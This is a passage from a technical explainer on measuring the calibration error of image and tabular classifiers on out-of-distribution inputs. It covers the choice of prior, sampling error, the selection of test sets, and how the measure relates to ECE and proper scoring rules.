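The paper's formula subtracts the largest *estimated* prior in the seventh version and the largest *true* prior in the ninth. Dey and colleagues add that calculating the OCE requires knowing the true prior.

The newer formula counts errors in the estimated prior, which the older formula could miss. Far from the training data, the output of the paper's own method tends to the prior it has estimated. If that estimate were wrong, the method could still approach a perfect score under the older formula, because the same mistake would appear in both the output and the target.

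The source of the true prior depends on the experiment. In a simulation, the researcher sets it. For tables of real data, Dey and colleagues sample the training points according to the class shares in the whole dataset. For photographs, they assume that all classes are equally common. Outside experiments, the true prior is usually unavailable, and the best substitute is a large set of records from the population the classifier is used on.

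When many classes are about equally common, the largest share observed in a small sample tends to be too high, because whichever class happens to be overrepresented becomes the maximum. If ten classes are equally common and an analyst draws 500 labels at random, the largest observed share will average about 0.12, although every true share is 0.10. Subtracting 0.12 instead of 0.10 would make an overconfident classifier look slightly better calibrated than it is.

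#### Rebalanced training data

Designers often change the class proportions in the training data on purpose. The hospital might train its classifier on equal numbers of healthy and diseased scans so that it has enough diseased examples to learn from. If the classifier outputs its training proportions when given random pixels, its confidence is 0.5. Its OCE is then 0 against the training prior and 0.45 against the hospital's real prior of 0.95.

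The OCE should use the prior of the population to which the classifier's probabilities are meant to apply. If the hospital reads them as the chance of disease among its own patients, that population is its patients, and the classifier's output needs correcting first. Provided that each class looks the same in both populations, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)\;P_{\text{new}}(y)\,/\,P_{\text{train}}(y)}{\sum_{k} P_{\text{train}}(k \mid x)\;P_{\text{new}}(k)\,/\,P_{\text{train}}(k)}$$

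The correction changes an output of 0.5 for each diagnosis to 0.95 for healthy and 0.05 for disease, which brings the OCE back to 0. It also matters for ordinary scans. When the classifier trained on balanced data gives disease a probability of 0.8, the corrected probability among the hospital's patients is only about 0.17. If the hospital skips the correction, the problem that causes an OCE of 0.45 on random pixels also affects its real patients.

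The same reasoning applies when a classifier moves to a new place. Suppose a second veterinary clinic sees 40% cats, 50% dogs and 10% toads. The largest prior there is 0.5, so a classifier that still returns the first clinic's priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an OCE of 0.2. The analyst should correct the classifier's probabilities for the new clinic before computing the OCE, and state which clinic's prior the result uses.

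#### The effect of a wrong prior

An error in the largest prior cannot change the OCE by more than the error itself. If π̂ is the value the analyst uses, the triangle inequality gives, for every input,

$$\Bigl|\,|c_i-\hat\pi| - |c_i-\pi|\,\Bigr| \le |\hat\pi-\pi|$$

and averaging over inputs preserves the bound. In the example with five inputs, using 0.45 instead of 0.5 changes the gaps to 0.45, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.35. The OCE rises from 0.18 to 0.21, a change of 0.03 for an error of 0.05. The change is smaller than the error because the gap for the fourth input shrinks while the others grow.

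If every confidence lies above both π and π̂, the OCE shifts by exactly the error in the prior. Two classifiers in this position shift by the same amount, so the difference between their scores does not depend on the prior. Their relative improvement still does. Dey and colleagues report this measure for each of 45 tabular datasets, dividing the improvement over the original classifier by the original error. Suppose a method lowers the OCE from 0.40 to 0.10, an improvement of 75%. With a prior that is 0.05 too low, the scores become 0.45 and 0.15, and the improvement falls to 67%.

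### What the largest probability hides

The OCE uses one probability per input and ignores which class it belongs to. At the first clinic, where the priors are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for toad, a classifier might give a cactus the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, in the same order. Its confidence equals the largest prior, so the gap is 0, even though the classifier gives the rarest animal the highest probability.

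The *total variation distance* exposes this mistake. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities, or equivalently the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one list into the other. Here 0.6 would have to move from toad to cat:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|0.1-0.7| + |0.2-0.2| + |0.7-0.1|\bigr) = 0.6$$

The consequences could be worse in the hospital. A classifier that assigns a probability of 0.95 to "disease" on random pixels has an OCE of 0, as does one that assigns 0.95 to "healthy".

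With equal priors, an OCE of exactly zero guarantees that the classifier outputs the correct, uniform distribution. If the largest of K probabilities is 1/K, none of the others can be higher, so they can only sum to one if all of them equal 1/K. When there are many classes, a score slightly above zero guarantees much less. A classifier with a hundred equally common classes could give 0.02 to fifty of them and zero to the rest. Its OCE would be only 0.01, although its output is at a total variation distance of 0.5 from the uniform distribution.

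A measure that uses every class avoids both problems. One option is to average the total variation distance over the OOD inputs, writing p̂ᵢₖ for the probability that input i receives for class k:

$$\mathrm{TV\ error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl|\hat p_{ik} - P(k)\bigr|$$

This error is zero only if the classifier returns the full prior on every input, and it is never smaller than the OCE. The table compares the two errors for single outputs at the clinic.

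| Output for cat, dog and toad | OCE | TV error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.70, 0.00, 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0 | 0.60 |

The two errors agree on the first three outputs and differ on the last two, where the classifier has the right confidence but the wrong probabilities for individual classes. The TV error still counts underconfidence as an error, so it does not help anyone who prefers a uniform output.

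Other distances would also work. Dey and colleagues use the Hellinger distance in their simulations to compare whole lists of estimated probabilities with the true posterior on in-distribution inputs. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the output. For inputs like the clinic's black images, where the prior is the right answer, this divergence equals the extra training loss from not returning the prior. It is about 1.17 for the reversed output and about 0.30 for the uniform output. But it becomes infinite if a classifier gives zero probability to a class that occurs, so one extreme output can distort the average.

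Full-list distances are much easier to compute on OOD inputs than on ordinary ones, because the target is a fixed prior that the analyst can subtract directly. On ordinary inputs, the target is how often each class occurs among inputs that receive the same output, which has to be estimated from labels. *A Variational Estimator for Lp Calibration Errors* (2026) does this for a family of distances by fitting a function that recalibrates the classifier's outputs. It uses cross-validation, fitting the function on some of the data and evaluating it on the rest, so that the estimate does not exceed the true error on average.

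### Sampling error

An OCE from a limited number of inputs is an estimate. Another draw from the same source of OOD inputs would give a somewhat different value. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent values is likely to be from its expected value, using only the range R of those values. With at least 95% probability, the distance is no more than

$$R\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

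For ten equally common classes, the gaps range from 0 to 0.9. With 1,000 inputs, the number that Dey and colleagues draw at each distance from the data in their tabular experiments, the formula gives

$$0.9 \times \sqrt{\frac{3.69}{2000}} \approx 0.04$$

An OCE of 0.30 would therefore have an interval from about 0.26 to 0.34. Ten times as many inputs would narrow its half-width to about 0.012.

The *standard error*, which is the standard deviation of the observed gaps divided by √n, usually gives a narrower interval than Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even if the classifier gives half of the inputs a confidence of 0.1 and the other half 1.0, which would make the standard deviation 0.45. Real confidences are usually less spread out. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error for 1,000 inputs is about 0.006, and the usual 95% interval extends about 0.012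 on each side of the estimate. This interval relies on the average being approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable for 1,000 inputs but not for the five in the worked example.

Both calculations assume independent inputs. A thousand frames from one video of a cactus contain far less information than a thousand separate photographs, so the real uncertainty would be larger than either formula gives. When two classifiers are compared on the same inputs, the standard error is better computed from the difference between their gaps on each input, since some inputs tend to produce high confidence in both.

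Neither interval covers the variation from retraining the classifier. Dey and colleagues ran each experiment with photographs using five random seeds, and their error bars show the variation between runs. For their uncorrected classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the OCE on random pixels was 0.28 with an error bar of 0.08. This error bar is twice the Hoeffding half-width for 1,000 inputs, and testing each trained network on more random pixels would do little to reduce it.

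## Choosing the out-of-distribution test inputs

The OCE is an average over the inputs the tester supplies, so a value means little without its test set. Dey and colleagues ran one CIFAR-10 classifier on three sets of OOD images and got an OCE of 0.28 on random pixels, 0.47 on the photographs in CIFAR-100 and 0.87 on the house numbers in SVHN. Testing more images would not show which value is right, because nobody can draw a random sample from everything a classifier might encounter, so testers have to choose which inputs to use, knowing that each choice tests something different.

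### Points at a growing distance

For tables of numbers, Dey and colleagues generate the test inputs themselves. They treat each row as a vector and divide all the training data by the length of the longest one, so that every training point lies within distance 1 of the origin. They then draw 1,000 points uniformly from each of several spheres, with radii from 1 to 5. Plotting the OCE against the radius shows whether, and how quickly, confidence approaches the prior as inputs get farther away.

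Ordinary neural networks tend to do badly on this test. Many of them use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, such a network's confidence approaches 1 as the input moves away from the origin along almost any straight line.

However, many points on the spheres could never occur as real inputs. Suppose a table has ten columns of quantities that cannot be negative, such as age and weight, and the analyst has not centred them. A random direction has a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing no negative numbers. Almost every test input would therefore include an impossible value, such as a negative age, and a simple check could reject the input before it reached the classifier.

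Radius 1 is also only an approximate boundary for the training data. If the data fill a square centered on the origin, scaling puts the corners at distance 1 but the middle of each side at only 0.71. About 85% of the points at distance 0.9 then lie outside the square, although Dey and colleagues count distances up to 1 as in-distribution.

### Noise and camera faults

Uniform noise is the easiest image test to make. Dey and colleagues fill a 32 × 32 colour image with 3,072 random values between 0 and 1. Because the values are independent and there are so many of them, about 95% of these images have a mean brightness within 0.01 of 0.5. The images differ in every pixel but have nearly the same brightness and contrast, and none contains a shape. A good score on them is therefore evidence about only a very narrow range of inputs.

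Noise images can be made in other ways, so a description of the test set needs to include the method. Hein and colleagues make half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training photographs and half by drawing pixel values from a uniform distribution, then blur them all and stretch the contrast. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) draws values from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 and clips them to the range from 0 to 1, which turns about a third of the values into exactly 0 or 1.

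Noise may also not resemble the faults a real system produces. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built a set of synthetic images to test specific weaknesses, some of which might matter when a camera fails. Many OOD detection methods did poorly on these supposedly easy images, including methods that worked well on natural photographs. The veterinary clinic would learn more from testing on its own black images than on random pixels.

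### Other image collections

Testers can also reuse a dataset made for another task. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is usually called a *near* test set and SVHN a *far* one. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for OOD detection, uses "near" when only the object classes differ from the training data, and "far" when the image style clearly differs too. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, associate near inputs with harder detection. When they sorted CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images by eye, they scored about 96%, where guessing would score 50%.

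Inputs that are easy to detect can still produce a poor OCE. Dey and colleagues' classifier was much more confident on the far house numbers than on the near photographs, so a tester who used only the near photographs would have missed its worst result.

A near set can come from the same collection as the training data. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) trains on 40 of CIFAR-100's classes and uses the other 60 as near inputs, which keeps the source and style of the images the same. Tian and colleagues divide CIFAR-100 into ten groups whose class names are increasingly distant in meaning from those of CIFAR-10. Plotting the OCE of each group would give a curve much like the one for spheres of growing radius.

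The classifier also affects how near two collections are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) tests networks trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 images. For one network, a method given labelled examples from both collections separated them with a score of 0.953, but the best detector without such labels scored only 0.635. The same pair did not cause this problem with a different type of network.

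Whether a dataset is OOD depends on the classifier. Wang, Chen and Su (2024), in *Domain-Adaptive and Subgroup-Specific Cascaded Temperature Regression for Out-of-Distribution Calibration*, test a classifier of handwritten digits on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They compute an ordinary ECE because a photograph of a 7 has a correct label for that classifier, though it would have none for a classifier of animals and vehicles.

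### Gradual shifts

Dey and colleagues also trained a small network to tell grey circles from grey rectangles on a black background, then gradually changed the shapes in three ways. They regard falling confidence as the right response to all three changes, but the changes are not alike.

- In one test, they blend a circle and a rectangle pixel by pixel. An equal blend supports both classes equally, so 0.5 is a sensible confidence whether we regard the image as OOD or merely ambiguous.
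- In another, they stretch or flatten the circle into an ellipse. A long ellipse is neither a circle nor a rectangle, but one with axes of 10 and 11 pixels is very nearly a circle.
- In the third, they vary the brightness of the shape. A dim circle is still a circle, and until it becomes too faint to see, a network that gives "circle" a probability of 0.99 is simply right.

Tests like these show where confidence starts to fall. But the tester has to decide where the original label stops being correct before treating that fall as an improvement.

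### Inputs searched for high confidence

Random test inputs may miss the rare ones that make a classifier very confident, so Hein and colleagues search for them. Their procedure starts from a noise image and calculates, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the confidence. It moves each pixel a small step in that direction and repeats this 200 times, keeping every pixel within 0.3 of its starting value on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting images still look like noise.

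The CIFAR-10 network that had learned to give noise low confidence had an OCE of 0 on ordinary noise. On the images that the search found close to that noise, its OCE rose to about 0.89 and its average confidence was 0.985.

A search can show that confidence gets at least this high, but a better search might find something worse. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, therefore calculate a limit that no permitted change to the image can exceed. Their system includes a second network that estimates the probability that an input is in-distribution, and mixes the classifier's output with the uniform distribution accordingly. If u is a guaranteed upper limit on that estimate for every permitted version of an image, then

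$$\text{confidence} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,u$$

With ten equally common classes and u = 0.2, confidence cannot exceed 0.28, so the gap from the prior cannot exceed 0.18. Averaging these maximum gaps over the test images gives an upper limit on the OCE under attack. A search gives a lower limit on the worst case.

These tests matter most when somebody might tamper with the inputs. The clinic's camera faults are accidental, so an average over real faults is more relevant there.

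### Test inputs that have a correct label

The class prior is a poor target when a supposedly OOD input shows an object that fits one of the classifier's classes. For example, CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 has a class called "truck". If a CIFAR-10 classifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.99 for a pickup, that is 0.89 above the prior of 0.1. Yet few users would call the answer wrong, even if the makers of CIFAR-10 had larger vehicles in mind.

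Fort and colleagues found this overlap in the opposite direction when they showed CIFAR-10 images to a network trained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10's trucks and CIFAR-100's pickups included similar vehicles, and many of CIFAR-10's "automobiles" were vans, which CIFAR-100 includes under "bus". Some of the images that the network rated as most similar to its training data were mislabeled, such as a fox labeled "cat".

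Other researchers deny that the two collections overlap. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats their classes as disjoint, and *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) finds no overlap. *OODformer* (2021) agrees that no classes overlap, but mentions "truck" and "pickup-truck" as similar concepts. The disagreement seems to be about whether to compare the class lists or the pictures. The pictures matter for the OCE because the classifier never sees the other collection's class names.

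The overlapping pickup class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so a gap of 0.89 on each pickup image adds only about 0.009 to the OCE. *Don't Collapse Your Features* keeps only 50 of the 100 classes, those with no direct counterpart in CIFAR-10. It gives bears and foxes as examples of classes related to CIFAR-10's cats and dogs. But a fox is neither a cat nor a dog, so it has no correct label in CIFAR-10 and is a suitable OOD input. Removing such animals makes the test easier but no more valid.

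The problem is much larger for ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the sets commonly used as OOD inputs for it. Excluding unclear images, 59.5% of those from Places, a collection of scenes, and 25.6% of those from a collection of textures showed an object from one of the 1,000 classes. Sometimes the categories match, such as "hayfield" and ImageNet's "hay". In other cases the object is incidental, such as the zebra in a picture of stripes.

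Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.9 to images with a known object and 0.3 to the others. Its OCE on the Places images would be about 0.66, compared with 0.30 on the images that are truly OOD. A weaker classifier that missed the known objects and gave every image 0.3 would score 0.30 on the whole set. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed this kind of penalty in OOD detection. In their example, a strong network recognized oranges behind a flying fox and the evaluation counted its confidence as an error, while a weaker network scored better because it was unsure. They then built a cleaner set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, checking each image by hand.

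Corrupted photographs raise the same issue for every image in the set. Suppose a classifier with ten equally common classes labels every slightly blurred photograph with a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90% of them. Its ECE is 0, but its OCE is 0.80. If it gave the same answers with a confidence barely above 0.1, its OCE would be almost 0 and its ECE almost 0.80. ECE is the right measure for these images, and Ovadia and colleagues used it for them.

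A tester should therefore look through at least a sample of the images before computing anything. Images that show a listed class need labels and should be counted in the ECE, while those that do not can be counted in the OCE. Doubtful cases are best left out, as Bitterwolf and colleagues do, or reported separately.

### Averages that hide a tail

Even with a clean test set, an average can hide a small group of inputs on which the classifier's confidence is at or near 100%. The table compares three classifiers, each with ten equally common classes and an OCE of 0.09.

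| Confidence on OOD inputs | Median | 95th percentile | Share above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 on every input | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0% |
| 1.0 on one input in ten, 0.1 on the rest | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 1.0 on one input in fifty, about 0.17 on the rest | 0.17 | 0.17 | 2% |

These classifiers pose very different risks if a hospital accepts every diagnosis with a confidence above 0.9. The 95th percentile of confidence exceeds 0.9 when one input in ten scores that high, but not when only one in fifty does. A few quantiles of confidence are therefore worth reporting, along with the share of inputs whose confidence exceeds the threshold the system will use.

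That threshold can be much lower than 0.9. For two ImageNet networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues compare, a confidence threshold of 0.38 accepts 95% of ordinary images.

When a publication gives only the OCE, a reader can still limit the size of the tail. Every input with a confidence of at least t contributes at least t − π to the sum of the gaps, where π is the largest prior, so for any t above π

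$$\text{share with confidence} \ge t \;\;\le\;\; \frac{\mathrm{OCE}}{t-\pi}$$

If the OCE is 0.09, the prior is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9, the share of inputs with confidence above the threshold is at most 0.09/0.8, or about 11%. Guaranteeing a share of at most 1% would require an OCE of 0.008 or lower. Counting these inputs directly is much more precise, but if none of 1,000 independent inputs exceeds the threshold, the true share could still be about 0.3%.

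Hein and colleagues multiply noise images by a constant until the network becomes almost certain, bring the values back into the valid range, and report the share of images that still have a confidence above 0.95. That share was 99.9% for their ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 3.4% for one trained on noise found by search.

### Where out-of-distribution begins

Dey and colleagues do not say how low the density must be for an input to count as OOD. Suppose each input consists of two independent measurements, each with a standard normal distribution. The smallest region containing 95% of inputs is a circle of radius 2.45, and the smallest containing 99% has a radius of 3.03. If inputs outside the 95% region count as OOD, the target for an input 2.7 from the center is the class prior, but if the cutoff is the 99% region, the same input is in-distribution and its target is the true posterior.

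Any cut-off of this kind also classifies some ordinary inputs as OOD. With the 95% rule, about 500 of 10,000 labelled test inputs would fall outside the region, and the tester could compute both an ECE and an OCE for them. Where the two conflict, the tester should go by the labels, because the prior is only a substitute for the evidence they give about the right probabilities.

Density alone can't determine which inputs are out-of-distribution, because it depends on how we describe the input. Recording an animal's weight on a logarithmic scale changes which weights have the highest density. For images, density depends on whether we measure it over pixels or over the features a network extracts from them.

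For a single OCE value, it is safest to use clearly out-of-distribution inputs, such as cactus photographs at the veterinary clinic, and to state the rule used to select them. For intermediate inputs, it is better to plot confidence against distance from the training data or degree of change, without a target line, so that readers can see how the classifier behaves without having to accept a particular boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

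## Relating the measure to in-distribution calibration error

Most of the inputs a working classifier receives are in-distribution, so Dey and colleagues publish an ECE next to each OCE. Both numbers are average gaps between confidence and a target. When all classes are equally common, they are nearly the same quantity measured on different inputs, but treating them that way can be badly wrong when some classes are more common than others.

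### Grouped and pointwise error

The ECE requires groups of labelled inputs, so errors within a group can cancel. The OCE uses a separate gap for each input, which prevents this cancellation.

Binning causes some of the cancelling. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.8 to 0.9. Half of its inputs have a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.89, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.81. Each half has a calibration error of 0.07, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to the ECE. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this cancelling and chance variation in the averages as the two errors that an analyst has to account for.

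Narrower bins would expose that error, but the definition of calibration itself allows another kind of cancelling. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs gives every photograph a confidence of 0.8. Half of the photographs were taken in daylight and half at night, and it is right on all of the daylight ones and 60% of the night ones. Overall accuracy is 0.8, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence is too low for the daylight photographs and too high for the night ones. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the general point that calibration is relative to the information that the classifier's output retains. This classifier's confidence doesn't reflect the light, and no check based only on confidence can detect that this information has been lost.

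If we knew the true posterior for each photograph, we could measure the error directly. Dey and colleagues call the ECE a surrogate for cases in which the true posteriors are unknown, and in their simulations they use the Hellinger distance instead. For two lists of class probabilities p and q, this is

$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{p_k\,q_k}}$$

The distance is 0 when the two lists of probabilities are the same and 1 when no class has a positive probability in both. If the true posterior of the predicted class is 1 for each daylight photograph and 0.6 for each night photograph, the distances are about 0.32 and 0.16. Their average is 0.24, while the ECE is 0.

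The OCE is built like this distance. It measures the gap from a known target for every input, then averages the gaps. But it uses only the largest probability, and its target is a convention for inputs like the cactus, which have no true posterior.

### The same error under imagined labels

We can link the two measures exactly by giving the OOD inputs imaginary labels. Suppose we draw a label for each OOD input at random from the class prior, independently of the input. The label then matches the predicted class ŷᵢ with probability P(ŷᵢ), the prior of that class.

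With K equally common classes, this chance is 1/K whatever the classifier predicts, so the expected accuracy in every bin is 1/K. Putting that into the formula for the ECE gives

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\Bigl|\frac{1}{K}-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\Bigr| \;=\; \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\frac{1}{K} \;=\; \mathrm{MMC}-\frac{1}{K} \;=\; \mathrm{OCE}$$

As before, we can drop the absolute value because confidence is never below 1/K. The weighted bin averages then add up to the overall average confidence. The result holds for any choice of bins, including a single bin.

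With equal classes, the OCE is an ordinary calibration error under the assumption that the labels of OOD inputs are independent of the inputs. Dey and colleagues found an OCE of 0.87 on house numbers, which is the ECE we would expect if each house number were labelled by rolling a ten-sided die. This puts the two measures in the same units, but whether the assumption is a sensible model of the inputs depends on the premise of equal densities discussed earlier.

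The equality holds for expected accuracy. If we drew the labels, sampling noise would add error. For a classifier that gives 0.1 to each of ten classes, the accuracy on 1,000 drawn labels would typically differ from 0.1 by about 0.008, so the ECE would be about that much instead of 0. Using the prior directly avoids this noise.

#### Unequal classes

The two measures can differ when the priors are unequal. The output that reverses the clinic's priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an OCE of 0. Under imagined labels, its prediction "toad" would be right 10% of the time at a confidence of 0.7, which gives an ECE of 0.6.

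The ECE can also be smaller than the OCE. The earlier classifier, which gives half of the clinic's OOD photographs a confidence of 1.0 and the other half 0.4, has an OCE of 0.3. If it always predicts "cat", its ECE under imagined labels is also 0.3 when the two halves fall into different bins, but 0 when they share one.

The triangle inequality limits how far the ECE can exceed the OCE. With π for the largest prior,

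$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; \mathrm{OCE} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\pi-P(\hat y_i)\bigr)$$

The last term is the average difference in frequency between the most common class and the predicted class. It is 0 for a classifier that always predicts "cat" and 0.6 for one that always predicts "toad". An analyst can compute it without labels, so it is easy to add to an OCE for classes of unequal frequency.

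The clinic's black images have real labels because the appointment book records the animals, so the clinic can compute an ordinary ECE on them. It should do so, because this would detect a classifier that labels every black image a toad.

### A classifier that always returns the prior

A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the class priors does perfectly on both measures, although the staff would learn nothing from it that wasn't already in the clinic's records. It gives every photograph 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for toad. It always predicts "cat", and 70% of the ordinary photographs show cats, so its ECE is 0 apart from chance variation. Its confidence on a photograph of a cactus is also 0.7, so its OCE is 0.

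It is well known that a useless classifier can be perfectly calibrated. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) uses the naive classifier, which always outputs the prior, to argue that calibration metrics do not reflect how good the probabilities are. Kong and colleagues likewise warn that random guessing can reach a calibration error of zero. Adding the OCE as a second measure, on different inputs, does not help, because its target is the prior and the naive classifier is therefore one of its ideal classifiers.

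A report therefore needs at least one number that measures how well the classifier tells the classes apart. Accuracy is the simplest, but when one class dominates, it can fail to distinguish a better classifier from a worse one. In the hospital where 95% of scans are healthy, the classifier that always returns the prior is right 95% of the time. A better classifier might give a tenth of the scans a 40% chance of disease and the rest about 1%. If these probabilities are calibrated, a doctor would find them very useful. But the classifier still predicts "healthy" for every scan, so its accuracy is also 95%.

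A *proper scoring rule* does separate the two. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a list of probabilities once the true class is known. As *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) defines the term, the rule is proper if stating the true distribution gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. Two common examples, both strictly proper according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), are:

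- the *log-loss*, which is −log of the probability given to the true class;
- the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome, counting the true class as 1 and the others as 0.

The hospital's prior-only classifier has an average Brier score of 0.095, and the one that picks out risky scans has about 0.068.

The table compares three classifiers for the clinic. On ordinary photographs, the second and third assign calibrated probabilities of 0.9 to the predicted animal and 0.05 to each of the others. They differ only on OOD photographs, where the second keeps its confidence of 0.9 and the third returns the priors.

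| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | OCE | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the priors | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.460 | 0.80 |
| Informative, confident everywhere | 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.185 | 0.39 |
| Informative, returns to the priors on OOD inputs | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.39 |

ECE and OCE together cannot distinguish the first classifier from the third, and they rank the second below the first. Computing accuracy or either score on the ordinary photographs corrects this.

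A proper score cannot replace the ECE, though, because it mixes two things. For two classes, with f for the probability given to the first class, y for the outcome (1 or 0) and R for the actual rate of that class among inputs with the same f, the average squared error splits as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-y)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(R-f)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(1-R)\bigr]$$

The first part is a squared calibration error. The second, called *refinement*, is small when the outputs separate inputs of different classes. The prior-only classifier has a calibration error of 0, so its entire penalty comes from refinement. Another classifier could have the same total penalty but separate the classes well and be poorly calibrated, and only a calibration measure would distinguish the two.

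### Why a low ECE does not imply a low OCE

Dey and colleagues' results include classifiers with almost no ECE and a very large OCE. They corrected the outputs of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with two standard methods, isotonic regression and sigmoid regression. Both learn a function from the original outputs to corrected ones. Isotonic regression allows any function that never decreases, while sigmoid regression fits an S-shaped curve. Both methods reduced the ECE to 0.00, rounded to two decimals. On images of house numbers, the OCE was still 0.85 after isotonic regression and 0.69 after sigmoid regression, compared with 0.87 for the uncorrected classifier.

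The correction learns only from in-distribution images, because Dey and colleagues fit it on 30% of the training data, which they set aside for this purpose. Suppose the classifier is right on 97% of the ordinary photographs that receive a confidence of 0.99. The correction then learns to replace 0.99 with 0.97. If an image of a house number also receives 0.99, its confidence becomes 0.97 too, which is still 0.87 above the prior.

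A better function would not solve this, because two inputs with the same output receive the same correction. Lowering the confidence on the house number to 0.1 would also lower it to 0.1 on the ordinary photographs, and their calibration gap would rise to 0.87. When OOD inputs produce outputs that ordinary inputs rarely produce, the correction has few labelled examples to learn from, and its value may depend mostly on the curve shape the method assumes. On random pixels, sigmoid regression doubled the OCE from 0.28 to 0.56.

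A correction can avoid this problem only if it uses something besides the output. *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (2023) also uses the density of the training data around the input. It tests the method on photographs of classes outside the label set and reports more robust calibration there. But it supports this claim with detection scores, which measure how well confidence separates OOD photographs from ordinary ones, not how far confidence on the OOD photographs is from any target.

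Low calibration error on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs also does not imply low in-distribution calibration error. A classifier can return the prior on every OOD input and still be overconfident on in-distribution inputs, because the two errors are averaged over different inputs.

### Pooling both kinds of input

An analyst could report one calibration error instead of two by pooling ordinary and OOD inputs into one test set and counting every prediction on an OOD input as wrong. However, the proportion of OOD inputs can then determine the result. Suppose classifiers A and B are each right on 90% of ordinary inputs, but A gives every input a confidence of 0.9 and B gives every input 0.6. If a share λ of the pool is OOD, pooled accuracy is 0.9(1 − λ), and each classifier's pooled ECE is the absolute difference between this accuracy and its confidence.

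| Share of OOD inputs | Pooled ECE of A | Pooled ECE of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 33% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

A is better than B when fewer than one input in six is OOD, and worse when more are. B is underconfident by 0.30 on the ordinary inputs and, with ten equally common classes, has an OCE of 0.50 on the OOD inputs. Because these errors have opposite signs, pooling the inputs lets them cancel, and B seems perfectly calibrated when a third of the inputs are OOD.

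A pooled score makes sense if the tester knows the proportion of out-of-distribution inputs in actual use. If one scan in fifty at a hospital is faulty, the score on a pool with 2% faulty scans shows how far doctors can trust the stated confidence overall. An even split may be convenient for a benchmark, but few systems are likely to receive inputs in that proportion.

Reporting ECE and OCE separately is more flexible because readers can weight them by their own proportion of OOD inputs. If the OOD inputs are given imagined labels, with every class equally common, a pooled ECE computed with the same bins is never larger than (1 − λ) × ECE + λ × OCE. The weighted sum is therefore a cautious summary, in which errors on one kind of input cannot cancel errors on the other.

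### How well the ECE can be estimated

An ECE is also much harder to estimate than an OCE, so comparing the two requires some care. The OCE averages the gap between confidence and a known prior, so its estimate is unbiased for any number of inputs. The ECE depends on accuracy at each level of confidence, which has to be estimated from the labels, and errors in that estimate affect the result.

Measured ECE tends to be too high when there are few inputs per bin. Suppose a two-class classifier is perfectly calibrated, its confidences are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and we test it on 1,000 labelled inputs. With ten bins of 100 inputs, the accuracy in each bin differs a little from the confidence by chance. ECE uses the absolute value of each difference, so the differences don't cancel, and it averages about 0.03. With a hundred bins of ten inputs, it averages about 0.10. An ECE of 0.03 on such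 a test set may therefore be due entirely to chance, whereas an OCE of 0.03 with equal classes means that confidence on the inputs tested averages 0.03 above the prior.

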